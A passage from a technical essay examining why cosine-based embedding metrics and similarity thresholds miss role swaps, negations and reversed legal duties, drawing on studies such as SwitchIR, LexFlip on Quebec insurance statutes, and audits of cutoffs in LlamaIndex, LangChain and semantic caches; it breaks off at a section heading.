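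Experiments on CLIP also show that real vectors keep more than the ideal ones. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP images of two objects, such as an orange square and a blue triangle, each with a correct caption and one with the colors swapped. On three synthetic image datasets, CLIP chose the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

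They then trained linear classifiers to name the color of a given object from the text vector alone. On combinations not seen in training, the classifiers were right at least 99% of the time. They still reached 85% with an encoder trained to record only which colors were present, not which objects they belonged to, so the test is easier than the 99% suggests. But CLIP's text vectors clearly contain the pairing of colors and objects.

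Koishigarina and colleagues concluded that CLIP's image and text encoders store the pairing in different directions, so the cosine between an image and a text misses it. Multiplying the text vectors by one learned matrix raised accuracy on one picture set from 58% to 95%, but made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

Two texts from the same encoder don't have this misalignment, but the size of the component still matters. A linear classifier can put a large weight on a small component, whereas a cosine counts each component only in proportion to its size. A classifier can therefore read the roles from an embedding even when the cosine between a sentence and its role-swapped version is 0.96.

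*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) describes CLIP's vector for a scene as approximately a sum of one part per object, with each object's part approximately a sum of its concepts. If both sums were exact, no classifier could recover which concepts belong to which object, so that information must be in the departures from exact addition. A text encoder could in principle do the same for roles by adding a vector for "buyer as debtor" to one for "seller as creditor". The order of the parts would not matter, because each part would already encode its role.

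Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, extend the argument to text with a theorem they label informal, and refer to Kang and colleagues for the proofs. The theorem covers any encoder that gives each sentence one vector, compares vectors only by cosine and keeps sentences close to their parts. For every such encoder, they write, some pairs that differ only in roles, attributes or negation can't be separated from true paraphrases by a fixed margin. For roles, they say only that the invariances are "analogous" to those for attributes. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the original result for relations stops short of a collapse. Real encoders also vary more than a strict impossibility would suggest. In the audit by Frias, the two strongest encoder configurations separated reversals from paraphrases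 fairly well when word overlap was equal.

### Training a model to notice swaps

Ralev and colleagues at the database company Redis also tested whether training a model to detect role swaps makes it worse at search, as it should if topical similarity and sensitivity to structure must share a vector's length.

They trained two versions of each of four embedding models. The ordinary version was trained on 100,000 examples, each with a question, a passage that answers it and a passage that doesn't. The other version was also trained on about 24,000 examples built from near-misses, the team's name for foils that keep most of the original's words. The near-misses added or moved a negation, swapped roles or attributes, or flipped a spatial relation. The team tested both versions on NanoBEIR, a group of search tasks that neither had trained on. The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to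 1 and measures how well the first ten results are ordered.

| Model | Ordinary training | With near-misses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

Search got worse in every model, but the cosines between originals and near-misses fell clearly for negations and spatial flips. For exchanged roles and attributes, the average cosine also fell, but a cutoff still couldn't separate those scores from the rest. Jina AI saw a similar imbalance in a smaller experiment. Training lowered the cosine between "He is standing by the table" and "He is standing far from the table" from 0.91 to 0.45, but for "She flew from Paris to Tokyo" and "She drove from Tokyo to Paris" it fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. Most of Jina's training examples were negations, which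 probably explains some of the gap.

The Redis results fit the theory, but they don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Each training run took about four minutes. Every near-miss example used an identical copy of the original as the correct match, so these examples trained the models to push the altered sentence away, but not to place a reworded true sentence closer than the altered one. The 40% drop may also have a cause other than geometry, because that model's result varied much more between runs than the others did, and the training step size depended on the model's size. The 8% to 9% drops in three small models are more reliable.

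### Comparing the two texts token by token

One way around the single vector is to keep a vector for every token and compare the texts at that level. For a query with tokens **q**₁ to **q**_m and a candidate with tokens **c**₁ to **c**_n, the token similarity map is a grid of cosines:

$$M_{ij} = \cos(\mathbf{q}_i, \mathbf{c}_j).$$

Search systems usually reduce this grid to one number with a rule called MaxSim, or late interaction, which takes the highest value in each row and averages the results. This is BERTScore's recall formula with the query in place of the reference, so it also ignores word position. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) points out that only a document's highest-scoring token counts for each query token.

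The roles show up in the positions of the words. The table lists the position of each source content word's match in the other two debt sentences.

| Word in the source (position) | Match in the swap | Match in the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| buyer (2) | 5 | 9 |
| owes (3) | 3 | 4, "owed" |
| seller (5) | 2 | 2 |
| 40,000 (6) | 6 | 5 |
| dollars (7) | 7 | 6 |

In an identical copy, every match would lie on the diagonal of the grid. Swapping "buyer" and "seller" moves two matches off the diagonal, which a program that reads the whole grid can detect.

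Ralev and colleagues compared five ways of scoring the grid, which they call verifiers. Three are simple formulas: the average of the whole grid, MaxSim, and a weighted average that favors matches at similar positions. The other two are small trained networks, a convolutional network (which looks for local patterns, as in images) and a transformer (the type of network behind language models). Each verifier re-sorted the 100 best results from an ordinary cosine search and scored 5,964 near-misses that the team had kept out of training.

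MaxSim was the best of the five at re-sorting search results when the embedding model stayed fixed. But all three simple formulas scored the near-misses almost as high as identical text. The two small networks gave them much lower scores, and the transformer did best on spatial flips when the team trained it together with the embedding model. The networks can separate near-misses from identical text because they learn from where the high values fall in the grid, information that the simple formulas lose by averaging.

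A faithfulness check must accept true paraphrases as well as reject near-misses. The paraphrase in the table also has "buyer" and "seller" crossed, since the passive voice reverses their order. A network that learns to reject every crossing would reject true passive sentences along with false swaps. The near-miss test measured only how low the false sentences scored, so it can't show whether the networks make this mistake.

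The words "is" and "by" distinguish the passive from the swap, and a grid of cosines may carry little information about such words. Kang and colleagues proposed a similar grid for images and captions, but had to replace the rows for words like "above" and "left of" with fixed patterns, one for each word. On a test of spatial captions where guessing gives 25%, their network scored 62.6% with these patterns and 48.6% without them, while CLIP scored 30.5%. On natural captions with two objects exchanged, a version of the method raised accuracy only from 60.2% to 63.8%.

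Keeping many vectors has a proven advantage for some searches. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studies queries that combine several conditions, each with alternatives, such as "red or blue, and cotton or linen". It proves that for some families of these queries, the number of dimensions needed grows exponentially with the number of conditions for a single vector, but only polynomially for a set of vectors scored by MaxSim. MaxSim suits such queries because taking a maximum handles "or" and averaging handles "and". Neither operation depends on who did what to whom, so the proof doesn't carry over to role swaps.

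### SwitchIR, a test that reverses the question

The Redis experiment measured the drawbacks of training for direction. *When Direction Matters* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) measures how well existing search models handle direction, using a test set called SwitchIR. Each item pairs two documents on the same topic that state opposite relations. One instruction asks for the first document and another for the second, so a good model has to switch its choice when the instruction reverses. In one item, an online retailer's report attributes customer refund requests to late courier handoffs, and the other document attributes the late handoffs to the refund requests.

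The relations come in six types: cause and effect, earlier and later, larger and smaller, container and contents, agent and patient, and giver and receiver. A debt is closest to the last type. The controlled set has 600 template-based items with reversed relations. The realistic set has 100 items, which Wu and Zhang rewrote as natural text with the help of a language model and checked by hand. Two easier tests serve as controls. In one, the instructions name different attributes, such as teenage or adult users. In the other, they swap which feature to include and which to exclude.

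For reversed relations, the main score counts an item as correct only if the model picks the right document for both directions and for two wordings of each. That takes four correct decisions, so guessing succeeds with probability (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625. The include-and-exclude test is scored the same way, while the attribute test needs only two correct decisions. The middle column averages six single-vector models and one that uses MaxSim. The last column shows the best reranker, a slower model that reads the query and a document together.

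| Test | Chance | Seven search models, average | Best reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different attributes, controlled | 0.25 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Include and exclude, controlled | 0.0625 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Reversed relation, controlled | 0.0625 | 0.015 | 0.292 |
| Different attributes, realistic | 0.25 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Include and exclude, realistic | 0.0625 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversed relation, realistic | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 0.470 |

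The joint score of 0.015 is well below chance because a model often prefers the same document whatever the instruction asks for. It is then right in one direction and wrong in the other, so it gets half of the single decisions right but none of the items. The models were not systematically choosing the reversed document, since they got 49% to 59% of single decisions in the controlled set right. The MaxSim model scored 0.003 on controlled reversals and 0.040 on realistic ones, consistent with its failure on the Redis near-misses.

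### When the reversal outweighs the fixed preference

Wu and Zhang derived an exact condition for success. Call the documents AB and BA after the direction that each one states, and write **y**_AB and **y**_BA for their unit vectors. Write **x**_AB and **x**_BA for the unit vectors of the two queries that ask for those directions, instruction included. The margin is the lead of the right document over the wrong one:

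$$m_{AB} = \mathbf{x}_{AB}\cdot(\mathbf{y}_{AB}-\mathbf{y}_{BA}), \qquad m_{BA} = \mathbf{x}_{BA}\cdot(\mathbf{y}_{BA}-\mathbf{y}_{AB}).$$

Let **μ** be the average of the two query vectors, Δ**x** = **x**_AB − **x**_BA and Δ**y** = **y**_AB − **y**_BA. Then **x**_AB = **μ** + ½Δ**x** and **x**_BA = **μ** − ½Δ**x**. Substituting these into the margins gives

$$m_{AB} = r + b, \qquad m_{BA} = r - b, \qquad\text{where}\quad b = \boldsymbol{\mu}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{y}, \quad r = \tfrac12\,\Delta\mathbf{x}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{y}.$$

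The term *b* is the fixed preference, or how much the average of the two queries favors document AB. It helps in one direction and hurts by the same amount in the other. The term *r* measures how well the change in the query lines up with the difference between the documents. Both margins are positive exactly when

$$r > |b|.$$

Suppose the query for AB scores 0.84 with the right document and 0.81 with the wrong one, while the query for BA scores 0.82 with the right document and 0.83 with the wrong one. The margins are 0.03 and −0.01, so *r* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.02. Reversing the query shifts the scores in the correct direction, but not enough to offset the bias toward document AB.

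If the two queries have a cosine of *c*ₓ and the two documents a cosine of *c*ᵧ, then *r* can't exceed √((1 − *c*ₓ)(1 − *c*ᵧ)). If both pairs were as close as Jina AI's two flight sentences, at 0.9884, *r* could be at most about 0.012, even with perfect alignment. Any fixed preference larger than that, perhaps from a slight difference in length or phrasing, would determine the ranking.

Wu and Zhang measured *r* and *b* for four of the single-vector models, separately for each item and each wording. Depending on the model, the condition held in 14.2% to 25.5% of controlled cases and 13.5% to 32.5% of realistic ones. Random guessing would meet it in 25% of cases, since it involves only two decisions. In a further 28.8% to 36.9% of controlled cases and 45.5% to 58.5% of realistic ones, *r* was positive but too small to meet it.

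They conclude that failures come mainly from a signal that is correct but weak. That is right for the realistic set, but their figures don't support it for the controlled one. The ranges imply that *r* was zero or negative in at least 37.6% of controlled cases, which is more than the share of correct but weak signals in any of the four models. On the template sentences, then, the change in the query often pointed the wrong way.

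Fine-tuning shows that the weakness isn't built into single vectors. Wu and Zhang trained two sizes of one embedding model on the controlled data to rank the correct direction above the reversed one. After training on a single type of relation, the larger model, with about four billion parameters, got 99.0% of items of that type right under the strict four-decision score, but only 28.1% of items of other types.

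When trained on five relation types and tested on the sixth, the larger model scored 92.5% on controlled items and 70.1% on realistic ones. The smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 35.7% and 13.5%. The larger model's score on realistic text varied widely with the unseen type, from 97.5% for agents and patients to 57.5% for givers and receivers and 17.6% for containers and contents.

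These results count against a strict reading of the superposition argument, since the fine-tuned model still represents each text as one vector and compares vectors by cosine. They don't settle whether encoding direction necessarily reduces search quality, because Wu and Zhang scored the fine-tuned models on SwitchIR, while the Redis team found losses on ordinary search tasks. A model could pass one test and fail the other, as Deng's best embedding model did after training on PAWS.

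### From ranking documents to scoring generated text

A similarity metric for generated text uses the same cosine as a search engine, often from the same embedding models, so the condition *r* > |*b*| applies to it too. In this example, the source and the swapped sentence take turns as the reference, and the candidates are the paraphrase and the swapped sentence. With the invented vectors from the start of this section, the source has a cosine of 0.954 with the true paraphrase and 0.960 with the false swap. When the swapped sentence is the reference, it becomes the true candidate and has a cosine of 1 with itself, while the paraphrase becomes false and has a cosine of 0.916 with it. The margins are −0.006 and 0.084, so *r* is 0.039, the fixed preference is 0.045, and the condition fails. The preference favors the swapped sentence because that sentence shares its wording with both references.

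Scoring generated text is harder than SwitchIR in this respect, because SwitchIR's two documents are worded almost alike, while a faithful summary usually changes the wording. The fixed preference then favors whichever candidate stays closer to the reference's words. But generated text isn't always compared with a near-copy that states the reverse. If a summary contains the only version of a sentence, the result depends on whether its score falls below a cutoff.

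*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) distinguishes between ranking search results and separating them with a single threshold. A ranking only has to place the relevant documents above the irrelevant ones for each query, whereas a single threshold has to separate all relevant query-document pairs from all irrelevant ones across every query. A model that allows such a threshold also ranks correctly, but a model that ranks correctly may not allow one. A model could therefore score every sentence that swaps debtor and creditor below its correct paraphrase and still have no threshold that works for a whole contract, because short and long sentences, or plain and technical ones, score in different ranges.

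The Redis team found that training for direction made vectors worse at grouping texts by topic, which a search engine needs. That loss matters less when checking generated text. A developer who wants only a faithfulness score could train a separate model for it and accept poor search results. The training examples would need to include true paraphrases as well as swapped sentences, so that the model doesn't learn to reject every change in wording.

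Metrics also have much less reason to use a single vector per text. A search engine computes its document vectors in advance because reading every document together with each query would take too long. A metric compares one generated text with one source, so it can read them together. The SwitchIR rerankers do this, and the best one scored well above every single-vector model on reversed relations, but it still got all four decisions right on fewer than half of the realistic items.

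## Statute clauses edited to reverse their legal force

Statutes are hard for similarity metrics because a single verb can decide whether somebody has a duty. LexFlip, the source of the BERTScore of 0.982 in the first section, tests metrics on 373 small edits to French sentences from two Quebec statutes. Each edit changes a provision's legal force, meaning who must or may do what, but the edits keep 93% of the words on average.

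The practical use is plain-language rewriting. An insurer that simplifies its contracts with a language model would like a program to check whether the simple version still has the same meaning.

### Two checks that a word counter can pass

Before LexFlip, Beauchemin, Saggion and Khoury (2023) had proposed a minimum test for metrics of this kind in *MeaningBERT*, in which a metric should give 100% to two identical sentences and 0% to two unrelated ones. The test needs no human raters because the right answers are obvious. Most of the metrics they tried passed the check on identical pairs, but few passed the one on unrelated pairs. They then trained their own metric on 1,355 human-rated pairs and 2,710 identical or unrelated pairs, and it passed both checks.

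Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, applied the checks to French legal text. They built the unrelated pairs by matching sentences from Quebec's automobile insurance law with sentences from its road safety code, and kept only pairs with ROUGE scores of at most 0.25. None of the existing metrics reliably scored these pairs near zero. Even the 2023 metric did so for only 0.67% of them, although its training on English put it at a disadvantage in French.

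The trouble with both checks is that wording and meaning change together. Identical sentences share all their words and all their legal force, while unrelated sentences share little of either. A metric that measures only word overlap can therefore pass. Let *o* be the ROUGE-1 score of a pair, and define

$$f(o) = 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ \frac{o - 0.25}{0.75}\right).$$

This formula gives 100 to every identical pair and 0 to every unrelated pair in the legal test, because the researchers chose unrelated pairs with *o* no higher than 0.25. It passes both checks, but it also gives 100 to the reversed debt sentence, which has a ROUGE-1 score of 1.00 against the source, and 67 to the true paraphrase.

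Adding identical and unrelated pairs to a test set also makes weak metrics look strong. Beauchemin and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of 297 legal simplifications, first alone and then with 594 such pairs mixed in. BERTScore's correlation with the target scores rose from 0.46 to 0.94, and that of a sentence-embedding model rose from 0.13 to 0.92. The added pairs made up about two thirds of the enlarged set and sat at the two ends of the scale, so a metric could get a high correlation just by scoring the identical pairs above the unrelated ones. However, BERTScore's typical error grew from 3.6 to 5.1 points on a ten-point scale.

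LexFlip changes the legal force of statute clauses while keeping their wording nearly the same, so no formula based on word overlap alone can do well on it.

### What the edits change

One of the two source statutes is Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act, published in the Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Assurance automobile*. The table illustrates four families of edit with translated, shortened clauses from the Act.

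| Edit | Clause in the Act | Edited clause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to permission (*doit* to *peut*) | The owner of an automobile must hold liability insurance (art. 84) | The owner of an automobile may hold liability insurance |
| Parties exchanged (*assureur* and *assuré*) | The insurer may cancel the contract within 60 days by notice to the insured (art. 91) | The insured may cancel the contract within 60 days by notice to the insurer |
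| Amount (*50 000 $* to *5 000 $*) | The compulsory minimum cover is 50,000 dollars (art. 87) | The compulsory minimum cover is 5,000 dollars |
| Time (*après* to *avant*) | The contract ends 15 days after the insured receives the notice (art. 91) | The contract ends 15 days before the insured receives the notice |

The edited clauses are grammatical, and some would make plausible law. The legislature itself relies on the first distinction, between "must" and "may", in article 84. The operator of a ride service must hold an insurance contract covering its drivers' cars, while a delivery company may hold one for cars that it doesn't own but that its employees use for deliveries. The two paragraphs use much the same words, but only the ride service operator breaks the law by having no contract.

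Swapping insurer and insured is closest to the debt example. In French, both words follow the same elided article, *l'*, so the swap stays grammatical and avoids the garbled output that Sentence Smith and ALEE sometimes produced.

LexFlip by definition labels every edit of a given kind as a change in legal force. This saves the cost of lawyers, but an edit can leave the law unchanged. Under Article 90, the contract renews automatically unless the insurer or the insured gives notice. Exchanging the two parties there gives "unless the insured or the insurer gives notice", which means the same thing. The next clause requires an insurer that doesn't want to renew to notify the insured by a deadline, and exchanging the parties there would move that duty to the insured. Someone has to read the clauses to tell these cases apart.

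### The margin fraction

A drop from 1.000 to 0.982 means little without knowing how far the metric could have dropped. LexFlip therefore divides the drop by the distance between the metric's scores for identical and unrelated pairs:

$$\text{margin fraction} = \frac{S_{\text{identical}} - S_{\text{edited}}}{S_{\text{identical}} - S_{\text{unrelated}}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the metric scores an edited clause like an exact copy, and a value of 1 means that it scores the clause like unrelated text. BERTScore with CamemBERTv2, a French language model, gives

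$$\frac{1.000 - 0.982}{1.000 - 0.193} = \frac{0.018}{0.807} \approx 0.022.$$

So reversing the legal force lowered the similarity score by about 2% of the range between identical and unrelated text. The last column of the next table restates each margin as the edited clause's score on a scale from 0 (unrelated text) to 100 (identical text).

| Scorer | Margin fraction | Edited clause, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
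| Seven embedding and BERTScore metrics | 0.022 to 0.039 | 96 to 98 |
| Token Jaccard | 0.079 | 92 |
| Language-model judge | 0.370 | 63 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.670 | 33 |

Token Jaccard, which only counts shared words, responded at least twice as strongly as any of the seven vector metrics. Replacing one word in a clause with 28 distinct words gives a Jaccard score of 27/29, or 0.93, because the old and new words both count as mismatches. A vector metric gives partial credit for the replacement. *Doit* and *peut* occupy the same place in a sentence and occur in similar texts, so their vectors are fairly close. If, for illustration, they have a cosine of 0.6 and the other 27 tokens match at 0.995, BERTScore is 0.981. Recognizing related words helps vector metrics outperform word counting on paraphrases, but it makes them less sensitive to these edits.

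Two-way entailment tests whether the original clause entails the edited one and whether the edited one entails the original. The second test matters for several of these edits. If the owner must hold insurance, then the owner may hold it, so the original clause arguably entails the edited one, and a one-way check from the source would miss the error. But the edited clause doesn't entail the original, because permission to hold insurance creates no duty to hold it. A one-way check would also miss a lowered minimum, since a duty to hold at least 50,000 dollars of cover implies a duty to hold at least 5,000.

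Anyone who used the old checks to choose a metric would have rejected the scorer that responded most to a change in the law, an entailment model. Entailment was the only family that would have failed the identical-pair check, which requires a score of at least 99%. An entailment model outputs a probability, which can be lower than that even when the two texts are the same.

Multiplying all of a metric's scores by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the margin fraction unchanged, so the rescaling that Zhang and colleagues proposed for BERTScore can't improve it. A curved transformation can, which is a weakness of the measure. Raising every score to the 20th power turns 0.982 into about 0.70 and 0.193 into practically zero. The margin fraction then rises from 0.022 to about 0.30, although the metric still ranks every pair of texts exactly as before.

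A metric may therefore detect the edits even when the margin is small. If every faithful sentence scored 0.99 and every reversed one 0.98, a cutoff between them would work perfectly. A small margin does make it easier for ordinary variation in wording to hide the reversal, but whether that happens depends on how much the scores of faithful sentences vary.

### The party swap

Of the edit rules for which LexFlip lists results, exchanging the parties produced the smallest response, with a margin fraction of 0.035 averaged over 13 scorers. Token Jaccard ignores word order, so its margin on a full exchange is exactly 0. The words "insurer" and "insured" appear in the same documents and often in the same sentences, so their vectors should be similar. In French, the two words also share a stem, which some tokenizers may turn into a shared token.

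The average margin of 0.035 on the party swap also limits how well any one scorer can have done. The 13 margins sum to about 0.46 (13 × 0.035), so if none was negative, no scorer can have exceeded 0.46, and one could have reached it only if the other twelve had margins of zero. Two-way entailment reached 0.670 over all the edits. If it is among the 13 scorers, it did worse on the party swap than on the other edits, and probably much worse.

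However, this result rests on only 14 items. Even if a scorer missed all 14, its true detection rate on such swaps could still be nearly 20%. Party swaps are the most relevant family in LexFlip but also the smallest, at less than 4% of the items, so a scorer could miss every one of them and still reach 0.670 overall by averaging about 0.70 on the rest. The overall figure is therefore of little use to a developer who worries mainly about who owes whom.

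### Human ratings that follow length

Developers usually defend a metric by showing that its scores agree with human ratings. For French legal text, those ratings come from FrJUDGE, a set of 297 simplifications that Beauchemin and colleagues built. They took hard-to-read passages of one to five sentences from two Quebec insurance forms, one for homes and one for cars, and had GPT-4 Turbo simplify them. Five law students then rated how well each simplification kept the original's legal meaning.

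The researchers define legal meaning more strictly than ordinary meaning. In everyday French, "automobile" and "vehicle" are close to synonyms, but under Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle and not an automobile. Even so, their scheme counts a simplification as inconsistent if it alternates between the two words, but not if it replaces "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout.

The students scored each text from 1 to 10. They first chose a bracket of 7 to 10 for an accurate simplification, 2 to 6 for one that seemed imprecise, or 1 for one that was plainly wrong. They then started at the top of the bracket and subtracted one point for each error. Errors could be invented facts, omissions, inconsistent terms, or "confusions", where the simplification contradicts the source.

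Pairs of students gave the same score in about 26% of cases, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10. Three of the students often gave full marks, while the other two gave the lowest score much more often. Beauchemin and colleagues accept the disagreement as a sign of how open legal language is to interpretation. That may well be true, but the ratings are still a noisy target for a metric, because each final rating averages the scores of a lenient group and a strict one.

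LexFlip estimates the human ceiling on these ratings, the level of agreement people themselves reach, at a correlation of 0.597. A feature that uses only text length reached 0.641, higher than every semantic metric, and had the lowest margin fraction in the study.

Text length can exceed a human ceiling because such a ceiling usually reflects how well one person's ratings predict other people's, and one person's ratings are noisy. A simple feature that captures part of what all five students responded to can track their average better than any one of them does.

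Length probably works so well because of omissions. Simplifications in FrJUDGE average about 14 words per sentence, against 19 in the originals, and a text that loses many words tends to lose details and exceptions too. GPT-4 was also limited to 100 tokens per simplification, which may have cut some longer passages short. If most of the errors the students found were missing details, length would predict their scores even though it doesn't measure legal meaning.

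Text length doesn't help detect a reversed clause, because changing *doit* ("must") to *peut* ("may"), or swapping the insurer and the insured, barely alters it. This is why the length feature's margin is so low. Reversals were probably rare among GPT-4's mistakes, so a metric's agreement with human ratings on typical simplifications doesn't show that it can detect them.

Length may also explain some of the performance of JUDGEBERT, the metric that Beauchemin and colleagues trained on about 180 of these ratings at a time. It reached a correlation of 0.74 on ratings it had not seen, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore. But a model that had learned mainly how much a simplification cut would also score well on that test, and the researchers did not compare JUDGEBERT with the length feature.

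Beauchemin and colleagues rightly argue that it is worse for a metric to rate a simplification higher than a lawyer would than to rate it lower, because overrating lets bad simplifications through. BERTScore gave a higher score than the students did in 82% of cases, and JUDGEBERT did so in none. The zero is suspicious because a model trained to match average ratings should score too high about as often as too low. It suggests a constant downward bias or a problem in the comparison.

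### Why the rubric held the judge's penalty down

The language-model judge in LexFlip reads both clauses and scores them according to instructions in its prompt. Its margin of 0.370 is about ten times that of the vector metrics, but a careful lawyer would probably penalize a reversed duty more heavily. The judge's penalty is limited partly because its rubric, like FrJUDGE's, takes off one point for each error.

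A clause with one reversed verb contains one error. Suppose identical clauses score 10 and unrelated ones score 1, a range of 9 points. If the judge rates the edited clause as accurate apart from that error, it starts from 10 and subtracts one point, for a margin of 1/9, or 0.11. If it puts the clause in the "seems imprecise" bracket, it starts from 6 and subtracts one point to reach 5, for a margin of 5/9, or 0.56. Only the lowest bracket gives a margin of 1.

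If a judge put 40% of the edited clauses in the top bracket and the rest in the middle one, its average score would be about 0.38, close to the reported figure. That judge could still have detected every reversal, because the rubric counts errors and does not require a wrong debtor or a missing duty to count for more than a clumsy term.

The 0.370 therefore depends on both the model and its prompt. Instructing the judge to give a score of 1 to any clause that changes who must do what would probably raise the margin. It might also make the judge harsher on faithful simplifications, a change LexFlip cannot detect.

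### The missing paraphrases

LexFlip has no paraphrase control, a set of edits that change the wording by the same amount without changing the law. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a control matters. Changing the patient's gender in medical questions changed the language model DeepSeek-R1's answers in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence of each question changed them in 14.1%. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but without the paraphrase control, the gender result would have looked like bias.

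One recommendation is to compare each targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of medical decisions using this comparison, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. The method can find real effects, as it detected a small gender bias in a different task, sorting biographies by occupation.

Applied to LexFlip, the control would rewrite about 7% of each clause without changing its legal force. It matters less for the vector metrics, which barely reacted to the reversals, than for the scorers that did well. If two-way entailment also lost 0.60 of its range on these edits, its margin of 0.670 would mostly reflect sensitivity to any change. If it lost only 0.05, the margin would be strong evidence that it detects changes in legal force.

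A study by Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, gives some reason for concern. They had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should preserve the facts, such as paraphrasing, simplifying and replacing a statement with an equivalent negation, and compared six metrics' scores before and after. One of their three collections consists of judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

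Scores from two metrics built on entailment models changed moderately, mostly on condensed summaries and equivalent negations. AlignScore, which was trained partly on entailment data, gave much lower scores to the legal summaries after GPT-4o paraphrased, negated or condensed them. The test isn't clean evidence against entailment, because Mujahid and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the source passages for each summary sentence, and some of the drop may come from comparing the rewrites with different passages. They also used an entailment model to check that the rewrites were faithful, which is a problem because some of the metrics under test work the same way.

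A matched paraphrase would still be an easy control because it keeps most of the original's words, while plain-language versions usually change far more. A checker most needs to catch sentences that reword the clause freely and also get the duty wrong. LexFlip contains none of these, since each of its errors appears in an otherwise exact copy.

The template edits may also favor entailment models. People who write training examples for these models often create contradictions by adding a negation or changing a number, and LexFlip's edits to verbs, amounts and times are similar. Party swaps look less like those examples, which would fit the low average on that edit. A high margin on LexFlip is therefore weaker evidence that an entailment model will catch errors a language model makes on its own. One entailment check that replaced a similarity cutoff in working software failed on held-out cases,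 as the next section describes.

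## Similarity thresholds in working systems

Many programs embed two texts, compute the cosine similarity of the embeddings, and treat the texts as equivalent if the score is above a fixed cutoff. Usually nobody reads the texts again after that. The first thing to check is whether the score measures agreement in meaning or only something that tends to accompany it.

### The cutoffs that developers ship

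LlamaIndex and LangChain, two widely used libraries for building applications on language models, both include checks that use a similarity threshold. LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* passes an answer if its cosine similarity with a reference answer reaches 0.8. LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter* drops a document as a repeat of another if their similarity reaches 0.95. GPTCache, which stores a language model's answers and reuses them for similar questions, has a default similarity threshold of 0.8.

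In an example from LlamaIndex's documentation, "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against the reference "The sky is blue", which is enough to pass. The example is followed by a warning that a high score doesn't always mean a correct answer.

Frias searched public code for checks that compare a cosine with a constant, opened 11 of the 36 candidates and confirmed nine. The constants ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. He then tested five shipped cutoffs (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) with nine embedding model configurations on two tasks, 90 combinations in all. He scored each by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of same-meaning pairs the program accepts and the share of different-meaning pairs it rejects. A program that accepts everything scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

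At its default setting, LlamaIndex's grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. In 20% to 90% of cases, LangChain's filter dropped a document that disagreed with its counterpart. Frias read the test suites of four such components and found no test in which two texts share their wording but state opposite decisions, so the developers would not have seen this failure in their own tests.

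Raising a semantic cache's similarity cutoff reduces errors, but the cache then reuses stored answers less often. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), a cache tested on short search queries reused a stored answer for 85.6% of them at a cutoff of 0.80, with an error rate of 34.3%. At 0.99, the error rate fell to 1.37%, but the cache reused an answer for only 10.9% of the queries.

*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes another cache, part of a company system, that was tested on 200 questions, of which 54 had a valid stored answer. Seven of those 54 fell below the cosine cutoff because they were reworded, while all 146 questions that needed a fresh answer passed it. Cosine alone would have given a balanced accuracy of (47/54 + 0/146)/2, or 0.435, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The system avoided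 the false matches only because it ran further checks, such as whether a stored answer about "current" data had expired. The test questions were probably chosen to be confusing, so ordinary traffic should be easier.

### A drift guard that approved everything

Frias audited a system end to end, including its drift guard, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original to detect changes in meaning. The guard defines drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity and raises an alarm when drift exceeds 0.4, which corresponds to a cosine below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it.

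| Rewrites | Number | Cosine with the original | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the meaning | 56 | 0.832 to 0.9997 | 0 |
| Kept the meaning | 15 | 0.869 to 0.993 | 0 |

The guard flagged none of the altered instructions. One, from a clinical trial, originally read "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" gave a cosine similarity of 0.9608 with the original.

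No text scored near 0.60, but a stricter cutoff would help little because the two ranges overlap almost completely. A cutoff high enough to catch the "Administer" version would also flag the faithful rewrite that scored 0.869. Even when Frias chose the best cutoff on the test data itself, which gives the guard an unfair advantage, balanced accuracy was only 0.573 on the first set of rewrites and 0.550 on the second.

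He also computed an AUROC for each kind of edit, which is the chance that a faithful rewrite scores above an altered one. For negation it was 0.433 and 0.442 on the two sets, and for deleting a constraint 0.480 and 0.467, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For changed quantities or units it was 0.160 and 0.067. For weakening "must" to "should" it was 0.000 and 0.125, so on the first set every weakened instruction scored higher than every faithful rewrite. The guard did worse on these last two kinds of edit, which look the most harmless, than on negation, the weakness people usually associate with embeddings.

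### Why reversals keep the wording and restatements don't

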